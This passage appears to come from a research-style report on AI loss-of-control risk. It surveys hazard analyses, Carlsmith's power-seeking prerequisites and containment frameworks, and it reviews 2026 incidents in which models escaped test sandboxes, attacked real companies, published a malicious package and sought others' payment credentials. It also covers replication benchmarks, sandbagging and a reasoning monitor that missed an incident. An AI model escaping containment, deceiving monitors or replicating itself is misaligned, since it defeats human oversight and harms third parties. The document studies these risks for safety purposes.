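*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI. The prompts cover each part of a control system, including the controller's decision rules, its picture of what is happening, its sensors and any delays. The paper demonstrates them on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

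In June 2026, Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent inside a typical AI company, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They chose not to use fault trees, partly because fault trees are poorly suited to gradual loss of control. Their diagram, based on public documents, contains a safety team, a software engineer, the agent and the company's code. They found 22 unsafe versions of the diagram's seven control actions.

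One of these is a shutdown command that comes too late because the safety team had to wait for approval or the warning was slow to reach them.

A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios for the 22 unsafe actions. These were too detailed to be useful, so a separate instance of the model grouped them into about 30 general types (the published table has 35). In one type, processes that the agent started keep running after its shutdown. In another, each controller assumes that somebody else is watching.

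The method makes analysts consider every control action in the diagram in each of the four ways, but it can't ensure that the diagram includes every control action or that anyone has thought of every cause. Grouping the scenarios also hides differences. For example, one type covers an agent that finds a way round a restriction, and there may be dozens of ways round, each requiring its own defence. The figure of 30 therefore depends on how coarsely the model grouped the scenarios and isn't a count of the ways to lose control.

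Carlucci and colleagues call their results candidates, not a complete list. They warn that the language model may have skewed the selection, and that other analysts would plausibly draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They also haven't confirmed that any of the scenarios happens in practice. Their analysis covers only one company, so it could help with the first step of the five-step route but covers little of the later steps. Barrett and colleagues have yet to fully address systems with several AI agents, systems that improve themselves and systems with no single controller, all of which are common in takeover stories.

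Carlucci and colleagues studied gradual loss of control with another method, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. In one pattern, staff grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions and drop monitoring rules that never catch anything, while reviewers face more and more code. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard at once, without any AI having to plan it. However, the method assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards, so it would miss a scheming agent that an attack tree could include.

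Comparing independent lists would give analysts a rough idea of how much they have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 routes, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If its 20 routes are also two-thirds of all routes, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so about five are missing. This works only if the teams search independently and every route is equally easy to find. Teams that have read the same papers or used the same language model will produce similar lists, so the estimate of missing routes will be too low. Routes that no human analyst could think of won't appear on either list.

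## Requirements other than skill: access, resources and goals

A takeover requires access and a reason to attempt it as well as skill, so even a complete list of routes and the skills each one requires would not show whether a particular system is dangerous. For example, a model might have all the skills for the five-step route, but run on a computer with no network connection, where its developer uses it only to check proofs. It would have nowhere to copy itself and no way to pay anyone. If the developer then connected it to the internet and gave it a company credit card, it might still only check proofs, because it had no goal that extra computing power would serve.

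### Carlsmith's prerequisites for seeking power

In a later essay, Carlsmith asked what must be true of an AI before it would choose to "go rogue", by which he means seeking power in ways nobody intended. He assumes that the AI would want power as a means to something else. His agency prerequisites concern how the AI acts:

- It can search for plans, choose between them and carry one out.
- Its behaviour actually results from such planning. A language model may be able to write a good plan without acting on one.
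- It follows its plan through instead of dropping it for something else.
- Its search includes plans for gaining power, so it must understand the world well enough to see how it could gain power and what use it would be.

Under his motivation prerequisites, the AI must care at least a little about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computers useful, but it has no time to break into them.

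The five-step route could take months, and the aim behind it would have to last that long. An agent that starts every job afresh may pursue an aim persistently during one job and drop it when the job ends. Its copies would also need to share the aim or find it in notes the agent left for them.

Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, because a good automated employee would meet most of them. He is least sure that these AIs will have long time horizons. Many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial argument for AIs that care about the unlimited future. But somebody will want an AI to grow a company over five years or manage a retirement fund. Training could also produce a long horizon by accident, for example if a model learned to avoid causing harm, including harm in the distant future.

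The incentive prerequisites are harder to predict. Carlsmith illustrates them with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances (ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition), how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion) and how content she is with her job (satisfaction). Carlsmith shows this in a diagram without numbers. One way to write it is that stealing is worthwhile if:

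p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Here p is the chance of success, and A, I, F and S are ambition, inhibition, failure aversion and satisfaction. Suppose A is 100, I is 30, F is 80 and S is 20. At even odds the left side is −5, so she stays honest. The table shows how good her odds must be before she steals.

| Change to the example | Stealing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
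| None | 67% |
| She fears getting caught twice as much (F = 160) | 78% |
| She likes her job twice as much (S = 40) | 80% |
| She dislikes stealing twice as much (I = 60) | 83% |
| She dislikes stealing three times as much (I = 90) | Never |

More skill raises p, so in the first four rows a skilled enough thief would steal. In the last row, no level of skill would lead her to steal, as long as her scruples apply to every way of getting the money. But an AI with many possible routes to power might find one that its inhibitions don't cover.

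Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover rely heavily on assuming an AI so powerful that it can hardly fail and can choose among many routes. Its aversion to failure and its inhibitions then barely matter, and it needs only to see *some* advantage in ruling the world. Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over to make sure it has produced at least one paperclip makes sense only if takeover has almost no downside for the AI. Carlsmith considers it much less clear that the incentives would favour an attempt by an AI that might fail or that has only a few unpleasant routes available.

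He finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI would have such easy routes, especially if abilities jump suddenly. He also describes a broader condition that is harder to avoid, in which people keep power only because AIs choose not to seek it or because active restrictions stop them. Developers can work on both the AI's motives and its options, much as societies prevent theft by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making it difficult.

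### Restricting what surrounds the system

Stix and colleagues built their November 2025 playbook around an AI system's surroundings because researchers disagree about capabilities and propensities. A company can find out which accounts its agent may use, but nobody can yet reliably measure an AI's ambition or inhibitions.

Companies have set different thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic asked whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind asked whether AI had already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A model might meet one of these tests and not the other, and neither company framed its test in terms of loss of control. There is also no agreed way to judge combinations of skills, such as whether moderate skill at both hacking and persuasion is more dangerous than great skill at one of them.

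Besides affordances and permissions, the playbook considers deployment context, which is the combination of a system's task and where the system does it. A system that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there would do severe harm and could spread before anyone had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

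For each affordance, they advise asking whether the task needs it and what else the system could do with it. An agent that answers customers' emails, for instance, could also use email to contact the human helpers in step 3 of the five-step route. If it must have email, its permissions could limit whom it may write to. Permission to run any code on a machine is much broader, because the agent could then act without its user knowing.

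Stix and colleagues also name three degrees of harm:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm that people can easily contain. In one case, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

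Stix and colleagues put the line between the first two degrees at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, and do not count Deviation as loss of control. The degrees are meant to reflect both severity and persistence, but the same economic estimate is used for both. A few unauthorised copies of an AI that did little damage but that nobody could remove would therefore rank low on both. This is a serious gap for studying takeover, because such copies might be the first step towards it.

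The playbook also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough skill and access to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so loss of control in this sense doesn't require the AI to have a goal. A malfunction seems much less likely to lead to a complete takeover, because the system would have to resist people's countermeasures and hold on to power.

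Stix and colleagues speculate that a society in this state will probably lose control eventually. Even a constant 1 per cent chance each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. They recommend monitoring, technical restrictions and emergency plans to keep the trigger from having its effect while the state lasts.

The European Commission's code of practice distinguishes a model's capabilities from other sources of risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must also examine a model's propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, and its affordances, such as the degree of human oversight. The law firm BCLP lists evading human oversight among the code's capabilities, and "lawlessness" and misalignment with human intent among its propensities. The code therefore treats weak oversight as an affordance and skill at evading oversight as a capability,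 although an agent that escapes notice may have benefited from both.

The code's obligations apply to models, not to the complete systems that companies build with them. But the Commission still expects developers to consider the software that will surround a model and the computing power it will have in use, as far as they can foresee them. Developers may also choose a change in affordances, such as a new tool, as a trigger for another round of light testing, so a model could need testing again even if nobody had retrained it.

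### The cyber-test incidents of 2026

These requirements can be checked against several real incidents from 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It discovered a fourth in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

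All four happened in tests built by the same outside company. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. It was not told which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also turned off the cyber safeguards that come with its released models, to measure what the models could do without them.

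- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then realised that they were real and stopped.
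- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task and finding that it couldn't.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic changed its mind in September, after researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away inconvenient evidence, and had pursued their task recklessly.

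The models behaved differently, though. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most reruns.

The table compares the four incidents with the requirements for a takeover.

| Requirement | What happened in the four incidents |
|---|---|
| Skill | Present. In the three incidents disclosed in July, basic techniques were enough. |
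| Access | Present by mistake, through the open internet connection |
| Planning and following through | Present, in runs that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours |
| Considering a plan to gain lasting power | No evidence |
| Caring about an outcome | Present, but the outcome was completing the exercise |
| A long time horizon | No evidence of an aim that outlasted the exercise |
| Incentives that favour the attempt | Enough for a break-in, with no sign that they favoured a takeover |

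The incidents thus did not involve the goals that a takeover would need, but they show that a model can take some similar steps without them. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package, and thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number, before finding a free email provider. Trying to get money it had no right to was a small version of step 2 in the five-step route, and the model did this for a task that would be over within two days.

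Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide evidence of their actions, coordinate with other agents or evade oversight. It was assessing its own models, and has agreed to let METR investigate independently. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which raises some doubt about the finding. Oversight could also have failed without deliberate concealment. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because, following the model's reasoning, it also treated the incident as a simulation.

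Better network security would have prevented these four incidents, but not a separate one that the UK AI Security Institute reported, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Only narrower permissions or a more restrained model would have helped.

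Restraint seems to vary between models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

### How much depends on the surroundings

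Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a way to separate an agent's behaviour from the weakness of its surroundings. The model treats an agent's work as a series of attempts. At each attempt the agent may finish the task properly, stop safely, "escape" by doing something outside its approved limits, or carry on to the next attempt. The chance of an escape at any attempt is:

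e = a × b

Suppose that on each attempt an agent tries something out of bounds with probability a, and its environment lets the action take effect with probability b. The chance of escape on each attempt is then e = ab. Let s be the chance that the agent finishes properly on each attempt, and g the chance that it stops safely. If these chances stay constant and the agent can keep trying without limit, the probability that it eventually escapes is e / (e + s + g).

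Suppose an agent has an impossible task, so s is zero. If a is 0.1, b is 0.5 and g is 0.05, then e is 0.05 and the agent has a 50 per cent chance of eventually escaping. Halving either a or b lowers the chance of escape to a third. Making the agent three times as likely to stop instead lowers it to a quarter, without changing how often the agent tries something forbidden. An agent that never gives up is certain to escape unless e is zero or someone limits its attempts. In the original example, a limit of ten attempts lowers the chance of escape from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent.

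Impossible tasks feature in at least six of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed. OpenAI's incident is the clearest case, because its agents discussed their tasks on an improvised message board. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the intrusion, so the lack of coordination in Anthropic's incidents was not typical of every developer's. METR's investigators found that OpenAI's agents knew Hugging Face was out of bounds.

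In 20 of the 22 incidents, the surroundings allowed an action outside the approved limits to take effect. The other two were experiments that researchers had designed so that the effects would stay inside a sandbox. In 19 of the 22, an environment that should have been isolated had an open route to the internet. These figures don't show how often AI agents' surroundings fail, since developers usually write an incident report because something got through and seldom publish one about an attempt that a barrier stopped. Bouke acknowledges that the reports don't give enough information to estimate either a or b.

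Experiments are better evidence, because researchers can change one condition at a time. Yu, Carroll and Bentley, whose results Bouke cites, found that agents using one model attempted forbidden actions in 82 per cent of runs and succeeded in 41 per cent, so barriers stopped about half of the attempts. In another comparison, the violation rate reached 85 per cent when agents had tools but stayed at 0 per cent when they could only write text.

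The agent's own behaviour also matters. Ying, Wu and colleagues tested agents with clear or weakened limits, and with or without an opportunity to break them. Agents lost control in 55 per cent of runs when they had both weakened limits and an opportunity, and in at most about 9 per cent under each of the other conditions. In a related test, restating the original limits cut the rate from 62 per cent to zero, even though the dangerous tools still worked. Giving an agent an easy way to stop also seems to help. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini let GPT-5 flag a task for a human, its cheating rate on a set of impossible coding tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent.

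Few tests record enough detail to separate these influences. Of the 102 evaluations that Bouke examined, 79 did not distinguish attempts that a barrier blocked from attempts that succeeded. A low escape rate in such a test could mean that the agent behaved well or that the barriers held, and only good behaviour is likely to carry over to a less secure environment.

### When skill obtains access and people supply the goal

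Treating skill and access as separate requirements can be misleading, because a skilled system may obtain access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's models did this when they exploited the software flaw, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that was already open. Bouke's review classifies both cases as open internet access, so its count of 19 incidents can't be used to tell how often systems gained access through skill. Bouke also warns that a and b do not have separate causes. What an agent tries depends on what its surroundings offer, and whether a barrier holds depends on how the agent tries to get around it.

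An analyst should therefore estimate the chance of access for a system with a particular level of skill, instead of treating skill and access as independent and multiplying their probabilities. A sandbox that reliably contains this year's model may not contain next year's, so testers need to retest it with each new model. The distinction between skill and access is still useful for weaker systems and for deciding who should act. For example, the company that built the tests could have closed the connection without knowing anything about Claude's abilities.

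Skill can also change motives. In the invented version of Carlsmith's example, the employee is honest when her chance of success is 50 per cent but steals when it is 70 per cent, with the same values. An AI might likewise behave well only because it expects to fail. This is one reason Baum's dangerous-goals term is hard to estimate from the behaviour of weak models. Restricting an AI's options reduces both its incentive to try and its chance of success.

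Goals don't have to come from the AI. In the cyber tests, people supplied the aim of breaking in. Someone who wanted to seize power could provide the aim and the strategic judgement, and leave the hacking and persuasion to a model that had no plans of its own. If that person ended up in charge, it would not be an AI takeover, because humans would still be making the decisions, though it might be just as bad for everyone else. It could become an AI takeover if the person lost control of the systems. The need for human direction also limits such a plan, since one person can guide only so many agents and their communications may leave traces that investigators can find.

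People can also give an AI agent a long-term goal without intending harm. An instruction to grow a company over five years gives the agent a longer time horizon than its training may have, and stored notes can carry the goal from one session to the next. So even if a developer finds no long-term goals in a model on its own, the products that customers build with it may still have them. The instruction doesn't remove the model's inhibitions, however, so it still matters whether the agent would refuse to steal for the company.

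Gradual loss of control, such as the slow weakening of safeguards described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, may not require anyone to have a dangerous goal. Carlsmith's prerequisites apply to an AI that chooses to seek power, so their absence does not rule out scenarios in which people hand power to AI.

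## Turning a required ability into test tasks: autonomous replication

In the first two steps of the five-step route, an agent starts unauthorised copies of itself and finds money and machines for them. These steps require autonomous replication, the ability to obtain computing power and run more copies of itself without human help. Researchers have tested versions of this ability since 2023. Letting a model try it freely on the internet would be dangerous, so testers use safer substitutes called proxy tasks. The meaning of a score on these tasks depends on how testers define the ability and choose the tasks.

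### The 2023 definition

An influential early definition comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked in the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a team that later became METR. They called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these things by itself:

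- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install itself on new systems and make improvements to itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another

To install itself, a system needs its weights (the numbers that training produces) and its scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and take actions).

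The list leaves out escape from the developer. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would limit the risk even if the weights had already been leaked or stolen. In that case the model would not have to defeat the developer's security, and whoever held the weights could train it further to bring out more of its abilities. If the definition had included escape, a model might have fallen short only because its developer had good security, and that result would not show that the model was safe if its weights were stolen.

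They were worried about ARA because it makes a system's other abilities hard to limit. Testers would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years. For instance, the copies might train better successors or carry out crude crimes such as blackmail on a huge scale.

### Twelve tasks and 48 runs

The team built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one version of Anthropic's Claude. Each agent worked in a loop. The model wrote its reasoning and chose an action, then the scaffolding carried out the action and returned the result. Each agent attempted the same 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs, and a person marked each run as complete, partially complete or not complete.

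One rough way to group the tasks is by the part of the definition they bear on:

| Part of the definition | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Making money | Set up a Bitcoin wallet; obtain a student's login details with a deceptive email |
| Getting computing power and installing itself | Set up a small language model on a rented server; write a language-model agent; make an agent restart automatically |
| Improving itself | Retrain a small model to handle longer texts |
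| General skills | Find a password in a set of files; list the most-read BBC stories; look up an election figure; find new employees' email addresses; make a phone call through an online service; count the dogs in a picture |

Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) and were fairly confident that any system capable of ARA in messy real conditions could solve most or all of them. The hardest tasks came close to ARA in difficulty. The team also gave the tasks different obstacles, so that progress in one skill wouldn't raise every score.

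No task required an agent to earn money. The agents often failed to open online accounts, so the testers usually supplied the accounts to see how the agents handled other steps. The 12 tasks therefore tested installation more thoroughly than earning money.

Researchers supervised the runs. In the deceptive email task, they intercepted the messages and played the student, who had agreed to this. They also overrode the models' refusals, to measure ability rather than willingness. In one run of the email task, they did so ten times, for about 6 per cent of the agent's actions.

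The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but couldn't recover when something went wrong. In the email task, one agent took more than a hundred actions, researched a different person with the same name and got stuck signing up for a web service. Another agent had to make sure its scaffolding would always restart, but it issued a command that would have shut the scaffolding down if the real program had been running on that machine.

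Kinniment and colleagues concluded that all four agents were far from capable of ARA. That finding is out of date, since it concerns models from early 2023 and later ones do much better, but testers still use the reasoning behind it.

### What a failed test rules out

If every system that can replicate autonomously would pass an easier task, then a system that fails that task can't replicate autonomously, just as a system that fails an indispensable subtask can't complete the route that requires it. Passing the easier task is much weaker evidence that a system can replicate.

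Suppose testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is capable of ARA. They expect a capable model to pass a set of easier tasks 95 per cent of the time, and an incapable one 30 per cent of the time. The table shows how the result should change their estimate. In the second row, a capable model passes only half the time, perhaps because it hides its ability or because its tools are poor.

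| | Chance of ARA if the model fails | Chance of ARA if the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models pass 95% of the time | 0.8% | 26% |
| Capable models pass 50% of the time | 7% | 16% |

In the first row, a failure is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, and even after a pass the testers think it probably isn't capable. In the second row, even a failure is weak evidence. Inferring from a failure that the model lacks the ability therefore requires tasks that are easier than the whole ability, agents that really try, and tools good enough that better ones wouldn't change the result.

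METR checked all of these when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its version of the ability, "rogue replication", includes keeping resources and evading shutdown. METR measured the model's time horizon on software tasks instead of testing replication. The time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, and METR estimated it at about 2 hours 42 minutes. From past progress, METR projected a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for rogue replication, partly because agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

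Whether the tasks are easier than the ability is partly a matter of judgement. A system that earns its money by programming can replicate without sending deceptive emails, so failing the email task would prove little. This is why the 2023 argument relies on capable systems solving most of the 12 tasks, not all of them. Tasks can also be harder than they look. METR found that seven tasks in its set were broken or unclear. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon to about 3 hours 28 minutes but didn't change the conclusion.

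Establishing that a model tried is harder. Testers in 2023 could see a refusal and override it, but a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer may look incompetent. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model was holding back. But in earlier tests, METR's automated monitor had caught only 79 per cent of artificial examples of reasoning that showed a model holding back, and the model could probably tell that it was being tested. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it didn't independently verify, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

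Kinniment and colleagues warned that the four agents they tested were not the best that could be built from the same models. Further training can also matter. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI's extra training was meant to make it more helpful and less harmful, not better at replicating. In 2025 METR tried two other kinds of scaffolding, which seemed to do worse than its own. It also allowed the model far more text per attempt than the model could make much use of.

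Even a sound inference holds only for a limited time. Kinniment and colleagues said their results gave little assurance about the next generation of models. The 2025 forecast covered six months and assumed no sudden jump in progress, so it doesn't apply to models developed since the spring of 2026.

### What later models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of 20 replication tests called RepliBench. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. AISI cautioned that its tasks are simplified and judged that 2025 models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.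 It had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

RepliBench scores each skill separately, and some of its results use a generous standard. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding *at least once in ten attempts* on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time would meet that standard. That success rate may be good enough when failure has no consequences, but an agent in hiding may not get ten attempts.

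*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026 by the research group Palisade, tested several steps in a single run. Agents had to break into a test server and install a working language model on it. The table gives the results for the two families of commercial models, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Broke in and installed a working copy |
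|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but got a working copy running in only two. Opus 4.6 therefore improved on Opus 4 at installing the copy rather than at breaking in. GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33 to 15 per cent if refusals count as failures.

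The commercial models had no access to their own weights, so instead of replicating themselves they installed Qwen3.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Qwen models did copy their own weights, and the most successful one did so in 33 per cent of runs. In one demonstration, that model spread from machine to machine three times, across three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human intervention after the first instruction.

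The conditions were easy because each server had one simple weakness, no defences and chips powerful enough to run the model, and the researchers told the agent where each server was. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. A population of copies would grow only if each copy produced, on average, more than one successor before someone removed it. At a success rate of 33 per cent, each copy would need more than three attempts on average, even on undefended machines.

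These agents didn't need to earn money, because they took over machines instead of renting them. A system could therefore replicate without meeting the 2023 definition, which requires it to make money. Testers who ruled out replication because a model couldn't earn money from freelance work would have missed this route.

Expensive chips may not be necessary either. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, described Anthropic experiments on cheap household devices such as television boxes. In simplified tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. Models small enough for such devices could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the usual rate. Deccan Chronicle's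 *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments didn't show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

Models now pass many tasks of the kind that agents failed in 2023, so those tasks can no longer rule out autonomous replication, but passing them doesn't establish that ability either. For example, neither of the replication studies that Uuk and colleagues graded showed replication continuing without human help against a realistic series of obstacles.

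### How a different definition changes the score

The objection about the controlling model is about what counts as a copy, and other tests define a copy differently. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as creating a working, running copy that can also persist and spread to different computing environments. Its benchmark grades replication and persistence separately, each from 0 to 5. Replication ranges from copying a file (level 0) through copying to a neighbouring system (level 2) to managing copies across many systems (level 5). Persistence ranges from none to surviving in a machine's hardware.

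The benchmark's five tasks go no higher than level 2 on either scale. The benchmark leaves out earning money and buying computing power, which together make up half of the 2023 list, because they are difficult to simulate. Eight models attempted all five tasks and completed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task, or 65 per cent.

Each model also gets an "R-score" out of 100, which rewards speed, low visibility and economical use of the computer as well as success.

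| Model | Tasks completed (of 5) | R-score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 52.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 52.76 |
| GLM-4.5 | 5 | 45.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 34.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 34.81 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 32.52 |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 7.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 7.58 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all five tasks but had the lowest R-score because, as Raizada and colleagues explain, it was slow and wasteful on two of them. The R-score is the geometric mean of the five task scores (the fifth root of their product), so a couple of very low scores pull it down sharply. For example, task scores of 60, 60, 60, 1 and 1 have an ordinary average of 36 but a geometric mean of only 12.

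The tie at the top is harder to explain, because the published formula gives a failed task at most half the credit of a completed one, and each task allows only one generation of copies. A model that fails three tasks can therefore score at most about 51, so either Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score or its count of completed tasks is probably wrong.

For a takeover analysis, the number of completed tasks is more useful than the R-score, since an AI that copies itself slowly and wastefully has still replicated. But that number also depends on how replication is defined. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts only a complete, working replica, including the model's weights, on other machines. None of SOCK's tasks requires this. Four of them use a single system, and in the fifth the agent only has to copy its code or program file to a neighbouring one. By the paper's definition,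 the 26 successes include no demonstrated case of self-replication. GPT-5 completed two of SOCK's five tasks but produced no working copy in the 47 runs of Palisade's test that it didn't refuse.

### A danger in itself, or a low bar?

Researchers also disagree about how much it would matter if a model could replicate. Some doubt that runaway copies would be very dangerous, because they would have to hide and support themselves while competing with AI companies that have vastly more computing power. A competent software engineer can rent a server and install a model on it, but seizing power would probably require expert or superhuman hacking, among other things. On this view, replication is mainly useful to testers as a minimum threshold, because a system that can't keep itself running is unlikely to overpower anyone from outside an AI company.

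METR treats rogue replication and the automation of AI research as precursors of takeover, and argues that the risk of takeover is probably low if a model can do neither.

Others reply that runaway copies could do the most harm when people want to slow AI development down. If companies agreed to pause, the copies would carry on, and even a moderate ability to improve themselves could then make them dangerous. Sceptics answer that a world able to enforce a pause could also keep computing power away from the copies, which would become easier to detect as they did more. But many powerful chips are already in circulation with little tracking, and scattered groups of copies might be as hard to eliminate as criminal networks. Both sides may be right, since copies could be very hard to eradicate and still unable to grow much. The danger would then depend on how well they could improve themselves.

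The low bar also misses agents that could sabotage research from inside an AI company but couldn't survive anywhere else. METR left such sabotage out of its 2025 assessment, partly because it was hard to decide which kinds to cover. The bar also doesn't help with gradual scenarios, in which people willingly pay for the machines.

AI companies have given replication less weight over time. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate. The 2024 version made the ability a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require them, and the 2026 version dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. These changes are reasonable if replication is not very dangerous in itself. But a developer whose model can replicate loses a fairly simple argument that the model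 is safe, and must rely instead on harder tests, the model's aims, or the strength of outside defences.

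## Whether a benchmark measures the skill the scenario needs

Testers can check whether a model has replicated itself by looking for a running copy. Persuasion, planning and political strategy produce no such definite result, so testers have to rely on less direct proxy tasks. They often choose a public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. A high score is evidence about a takeover step only if the benchmark measures the skill the step requires.

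### Three kinds of validity

Uuk and colleagues judge tests of AI by three kinds of validity, which they adapted from a 2025 framework by Salaudeen and colleagues. The examples here come from the invented five-step route.

- **Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the property that testers say it measures. Suppose they assess a model's ability to win people's help (step 3) with an exam on the psychology of persuasion. A model could get full marks by recalling textbooks and still persuade nobody.
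- **Content validity** is the degree to which a test covers every important part of the property. If an agent rents a server with the testers' money, the test covers only half of step 2, because the agent never has to obtain any money itself.
- **External validity** is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. An agent might resist shutdown (step 4) in a simulation with one inattentive administrator, then fail against a company's security staff.

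Poor validity can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. The persuasion exam would overstate the skill of a model that has only learned the theory, and understate the skill of one that persuades people well without knowing the theory.

### How TakeOverBench links scenarios to scores

TakeOverBench is a website that tracks AI's progress towards being able to take over. Two campaigning organisations, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched it in January 2026. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful systems, and the Observatory tries to inform public debate. Both want people to take the danger more seriously, but they explain their choices and publish the project openly so that others can correct it.

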